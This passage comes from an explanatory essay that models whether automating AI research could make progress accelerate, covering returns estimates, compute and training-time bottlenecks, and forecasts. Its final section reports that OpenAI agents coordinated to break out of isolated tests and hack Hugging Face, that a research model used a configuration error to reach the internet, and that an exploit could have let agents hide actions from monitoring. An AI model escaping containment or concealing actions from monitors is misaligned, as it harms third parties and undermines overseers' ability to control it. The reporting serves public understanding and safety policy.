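$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

If software efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, $r$ is 1.5. When growth is steady, we can estimate only this ratio from it, so the same history fits both of the examples with an $r$ of 1.2.

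In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey methods for estimating such returns and apply them to cases ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software, but stress that the estimates are hard to make. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that studies of software and AI, like those of agriculture and semiconductors, find that progress doesn't accelerate if research input stays fixed. Any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to that input.

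Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from the past effect of research on AI algorithms that the feedback might overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, follow up with a simulation. They start from the growth of research labour and the resulting improvements in software, then adjust for limited computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their estimate of $r$ ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

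They put the probability that progress accelerates at about 60%. They treat equal proportional changes in $r$ as equally likely across the range, which places 58% of the probability above 1. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the range's two endpoints, which involve a good deal of judgement.

Davidson and Houlden also let $r$ fall by a fixed amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of how good software can become. They guess that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, or 20 to 53 doublings. If $r$ starts at its median value of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings. Progress would therefore stop accelerating after roughly three to nine doublings, but it would continue.

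Overall, they forecast a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. Much of this speedup comes from a one-time boost. They assume that AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally able systems thinking 30 times as fast, which makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, an eightfold boost would produce four years' worth of progress per year even if $r$ were exactly 1 and progress did not accelerate further.

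The newest estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, is simpler. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research input, meaning staff and computing power for experiments, has grown at about the same rate. That gives $r = \ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$, which is on the boundary.

They also list other measurements of algorithmic progress. Putting these into the same formula, with research input still tripling every year, gives very different answers:

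| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the gain | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5×, small models | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.37 |
| 2.5×, leading models | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.83 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.00 |
| 10×, all of training | Anson Ho's best guess | 2.10 |

The research input is uncertain too. If it had only doubled each year, the 3× estimate would give an $r$ of 1.58. The available evidence can't establish whether $r$ is above or below 1.

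All these estimates also assume that research by AI runs into diminishing returns in the same way as research by humans. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that could clear the lower branches very quickly but be of little use for the rest of the tree. If AI agents work this way, their early successes would suggest a higher $r$ than their later work could sustain.

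### Whether the loop is strong enough today

The assumption that $R = A$ belongs to a future in which AI does all the research. To judge the present, Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into steps that they can estimate separately. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research, and research improves the software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The loop accelerates without any outside help if

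$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here $u$ is the proportional increase in research for each additional ECI point. The 6.5 is how many points AI gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72), so tripling the efficiency adds about seven points. With $r$ at 1, the threshold for $u$ is $1/6.5$, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

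The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. The survey of Anthropic's staff described earlier put the gain at fourfold, or 9% per point over those 16 points. At that rate, tripling software efficiency would increase research by only about 86%, too little to keep up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

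The survey probably overstates the gain, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But other plausible changes would reverse the conclusion. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and if AI only started to help during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19%. The highest rate of algorithmic progress implies an $r$ of 2.1, which would lower the threshold to 7%, below the 9% estimate. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

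A self-improvement loop can speed up progress even if it is too weak to sustain acceleration. With the central estimates, the loop's strength is about 0.56, below the 1 needed to sustain acceleration. In the long run, steady growth in staff and research computing would then improve software $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without the loop. This speed-up would fade if the growth in staff and computing stopped. The calculation leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money that is then spent on more chips.

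In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, fully automated research can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Good's argument therefore fails even if a machine can do the designing, which he assumed would be enough to cause an explosion.

### Three kinds of search

An architecture search can be blind, guided by a designer whose skill stays the same, or guided by a designer that improves along with its designs. Yudkowsky describes a similar progression in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Natural selection changes genes, but genes have rarely changed how selection works. Sexual reproduction is one of the few exceptions. People have invented science and writing, but they still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. He compares both processes to something that leaps from island to island but "doesn't change its legs". An AI that could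 redesign itself completely could change every part of itself, including the parts that do the redesigning.

The growth model quantifies the difference. In the first two kinds of search, $R$ is constant, so with $\beta$ at 1 the designs improve by the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table assumes that a skilled designer makes progress ten times as fast as blind search. In the last two rows, the designer starts with that skill, which then rises in proportion to $A$.

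| Search | Time to 2× | To 4× | To 32× | To 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 10 years | 30 years | 310 years | 10,230 years |
| Guided, fixed skill | 1 year | 3 years | 31 years | 1,023 years |
| Guided, rising skill, $r = 0.8$ | 1 year | 2.1 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| Guided, rising skill, $r = 1.2$ | 1 year | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |

Guidance at a fixed level makes the search ten times as fast, however good the designs become. Better designs speed up the search only if its skill rises with them. Such a search gets far ahead of the others even when $r$ is below 1, but each doubling takes less time than the last only when $r$ is above 1.

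The architecture searches described earlier mostly belong in the first two groups. The evolutionary search of Real and colleagues made random changes throughout. ASI-Arch used the same two OpenAI models for the whole search, which fits the linear growth in its number of discoveries. Its notes may have made later proposals better informed, as notes seem to have done for the team of 16 agents. But when that team found a better memory for linear attention, the next proposal still came from GPT-6 Astra, which did not contain the new memory. As in A-Evolve-Training, the improved model never ran the next round.

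*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) simulates a closed loop of self-improvement in which possible programs are points on a grid, each with a certain strength. At each step, the current program searches the area around it and becomes the strongest program it finds. Stronger programs can search a larger area. In one run, strength rose from 11 to 79, then 173, then 246 in three steps. After that, the only growth came from an assumed 0.1% increase in hardware per step. Nine of the 14 runs had at least one sudden jump after the first step.

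The simulation is weak evidence about real AI, as its author admits. He ran each setting only once, and neighbouring points on his grid have similar strengths, whereas a small edit can ruin a real program. But the simulation illustrates how a search that grows stronger also exhausts a limited space sooner. After that, its extra strength is useless unless something widens the space.

Architecture may also be a poor place for such a loop to start. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little effort to check, and they name architecture design as a case where checking takes a lot of effort. The returns also look low, since newer model recipes supplied only about a third of the recent efficiency gain in Patel and Han's comparison. If all of software has an $r$ of about 1, and research on recipes grew as fast as the rest, recipes alone have an $r$ of about a third.

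With $\beta$ at 1 and a first doubling of one year, ten doublings would then take about 170 years. This figure is based on the modest improvements of 2019 to 2025, so another advance as large as the transformer would shorten it considerably. Without such an advance, if an AI improved only its own architecture, each improvement would help it find the next, but progress would still slow down. An AI that also improved its training data and methods would have a better chance of speeding up.

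## What could slow the process or make it jump?

In the growth model, better software speeds up research immediately. Laboratories also have to train each new design, and a training run takes the same time however skilled the researcher is.

### Waiting for the training run

Suppose a laboratory spends two months designing a model and three months training it, so that training takes up 60% of the cycle. If AI does the design work $m$ times as fast, the whole cycle becomes

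$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/m}$$

times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast speeds up the cycle by a factor of 1.56, and thinking infinitely fast by $1/0.6$, or 1.67. Engineers call this Amdahl's law.

Three months is a realistic figure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that training a leading model can take that long or longer. They mention that a laboratory could shorten the wait by continuing to improve one model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. If the three months shrank to three weeks, the limit in the example would rise from 1.67 to about 7. Nobody knows how far either approach can go, and the first is less useful for architecture because a fundamentally new structure usually has to be trained from scratch.

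Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how a minimum time per round affects runaway growth. If an AI starts with an ability $A$ of 1 and adds $A^2$ to it in each round, its ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 over four rounds. That is extremely fast, but ability remains finite after any number of rounds. If the same rule worked continuously, as in the growth model, ability would reach infinity in the time of a single round. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

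A minimum round time still allows rapid progress. If every round doubles ability and takes three months, ability grows 16-fold in a year. With one-month rounds it grows about 4,000-fold. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, then settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally plateau. Some improvements, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take only seconds per round, but he expects them to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

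### More researchers, the same chips

Research also needs chips for its experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so research labour could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

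How much that would help depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

Here $F$ is research output, $K$ the compute for experiments, $L$ the amount of research labour, and $\gamma$ the weight of compute. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. With equal weights and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, the formula simplifies to $F = 2KL/(K+L)$. If both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows, output changes as follows:

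| Research labour | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

In the second column, even unlimited researchers can only double output, because the chips can't test their ideas fast enough. Output has a ceiling whenever $\sigma$ is below 1, but the ceiling rises steeply as $\sigma$ approaches 1. With equal weights, it is a factor of 2 for a $\sigma$ of 0.5, 16 for 0.8 and 512 for 0.9.

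Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and a company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If the ratio of wages to compute prices doubles and compute per employee quadruples, for example, $\sigma$ is 2. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which means that limited compute would not put a ceiling on progress.

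Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models, which keep growing. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the leading model uses a hundred times as much, each such experiment costs ten times as much as before. When they counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, adding researchers contributes nothing without more experiments.

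The two answers are about as far apart as they could be, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would cancel out if the true ratio stayed constant, but not if it changed over the years. The second answer is especially fragile, because a fixed ratio means that the number of full-size experiments never changes in the data.

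The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on output, although with equal weights that ceiling would be about 300 times the starting output.

One reply is that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility, but a fixed advantage only raises the limit. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such predictions, but acknowledge that small tests may reveal little about much larger models. The small-scale architecture tests described earlier have a mixed record.

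Better algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they make the experiments and the full-size model more efficient by the same proportion. Some algorithms also need a great deal of training compute before they are useful at all. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 leaves it at 100 until somebody buys more chips. The transformer has some of this character, since its advantage grows with scale. But researchers may have found algorithms of this type because compute was growing so fast, and with a fixed supply of chips they might look for other kinds.

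### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will help build better AI, but expects friction to offset much of the gain. He thinks progress will look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

One reason the process could slow is that agents are good at improving a single score, while a leading model has to be good at many things. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. So far, agents have done worst on open-ended tasks and on research questions that had no score, which is consistent with his view.

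He also doubts that adding agents will help for long. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think up 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. An AI manager might do better, but copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. If their proposals were independent draws from the same pool, as in random search, going from a thousand proposals to a million would only double the number that beat all earlier ones. Real agents can do better by learning from one another's results, and varied backgrounds like those in the team of 16 may help too.

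Finally, people decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly, but he doubts any company would leave billions of dollars of compute entirely to AI.

Lambert expects AI to take over basic model research, including decisions about architecture, but doubts that it will find the next fundamentally new approach. When he was a graduate student, there was great excitement about AutoML, but AutoML never changed his job. Today's agents can do much more than those systems, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI's limits, but it is a fair warning that research tools get oversold.

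The tasks that only people can do could slow the whole process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of tasks that can't fully replace one another, and assumes that better AI shrinks the share only people can do. If unlimited AI handles all tasks except a share $h$, every human researcher moves to those, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is multiplied by $1/h^2$. It quadruples if people keep half the tasks and rises a hundredfold if they keep a tenth. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters more than making AI faster at the others. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so the real gains could be much smaller.

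### One big advance or many small ones

A single discovery could also bring a large gain at once. Yudkowsky finds a precedent in human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and since then people have gone from ape-like abilities to science and industry. If fairly small changes to a brain had such large effects, small changes to an AI might too.

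Culture is one possible explanation for how a jump could happen. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill lasts $1/(1-p)$ generations on average. That is 10 generations at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in copying can therefore produce a large increase in what a group retains. The increase may be gradual, though, because some skills are easier to copy than others.

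Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Evolution selected for offspring, not technology, so it could miss simple changes that would have made apes much better at building a civilisation. AI developers are always looking for more useful systems, and many of them are competing, so somebody should find each small improvement soon after it becomes possible, leaving few large ones to discover suddenly. He expects the transition to be gradual but far faster than most people imagine.

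Progress could jump if all the competitors have been searching in the wrong place. If they overlook a good idea for ten years while their computers become a thousand times as powerful, the idea will benefit from all that extra power as soon as someone finds it.

The history of the transformer supports parts of both arguments. Translation systems already combined attention with recurrent networks before the transformer appeared in 2017, and other laboratories could copy the published design. The transformer's reduction in compute was 352-fold at the scale of 2023. By Gundlach and colleagues' scaling exponents, it would have been about 24-fold at a thousandth of that compute, roughly the scale of the first transformers. If efficiency normally triples each year, a 24-fold gain equals almost three years of progress from one invention. The rest of the advantage appeared gradually as laboratories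 built larger models.

If nobody had found the transformer until 2023, the full 352-fold saving would have been available at once. A successor discovered today would start with today's computers, so a jump larger than the one in 2017 is possible. But the transformer's advantage was already clear in small experiments, and such a design is less likely to go undiscovered for years as more automated searches are run. A jump seems most plausible if one company's AI becomes far better at searching than its rivals' and the company keeps the results secret.

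Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate case, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose a model's compute is divided equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes infinitely efficient, the model as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other. Observers might easily mistake the beginning of a spurt for an explosion.

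### Forecasts and their conditions

Most forecasts of acceleration depend on an earlier event, and they define acceleration differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other forecasts, from a METR study and from Clark. Whitfill and Wu mention *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence arrives in 2027.

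| Forecasters | Date | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in a survey | 2024 | 20% chance of explosive growth (median) | Two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply |
| Experts in METR's study | August 2025 | 20% chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 (median) | None |
| Superforecasters in METR's study | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same | None |
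| Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor | None |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | Progress becomes ten times as fast within about 1.5 years | Full automation of AI research, steady returns and no other bottleneck |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software. Clark's forecast and the one from METR's study are compatible, because an AI might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress. Training and experiments would still take time.

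Chan and colleagues also report that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects in mid-2028. Ord points out two problems with METR's time horizon, the measure behind these figures. METR's current tasks take people at most 16 hours, so the extrapolations go far beyond anything it has tested. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, which don't cover everything a researcher does.

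The tenfold speed-up comes from the growth model. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, so $r$ is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

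A $\lambda$ of 1.40 looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas Ord and others assume the rate can at most double. With a $\lambda$ of 1 and the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years, so the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on $\lambda$. It depends much more on $r$, whose 90% range includes values below 1 in two of the three areas.

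The condition that no other bottleneck appears is also hard to meet. Besides chips and training time, a shortage of data could slow progress. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet data to sustain even the current pace of AI progress. AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Biology and other subjects that rely on experiments in the physical world may be harder to speed up.

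### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also pause the process themselves, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, about 1,200 of its agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. The new monitoring, which continues after the pause, adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

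In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* puts the pause at 11 days. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them in October that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified this.

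These pauses were short. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, 11 days is about 8% of one doubling. At ten times the current pace, an 11-day pause would delay almost four months' worth of today's progress. Safety problems might also appear faster at that pace, so pauses would become more necessary as each one delayed more progress. OpenAI chose when to end both of its pauses, and its rivals did not have to stop.

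Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare stronger measures before progress accelerates. Their suggestions include safety requirements for continuing development, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to verify that competitors comply with an agreement. They also warn that a government could misuse these powers to hold back every company except a favoured one. Ord suggests making laboratories report how long each round of improvement takes, since a rapid fall in that time would be an early sign of runaway growth.

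Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. How much such cancellations would slow self-improvement depends on how well AI researchers can make up for missing experiments with more thought, the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If large experiments are essential, limiting chips would limit the pace of research. If they aren't, governments would have to limit the automated research itself, which is harder to see from outside than a data centre.
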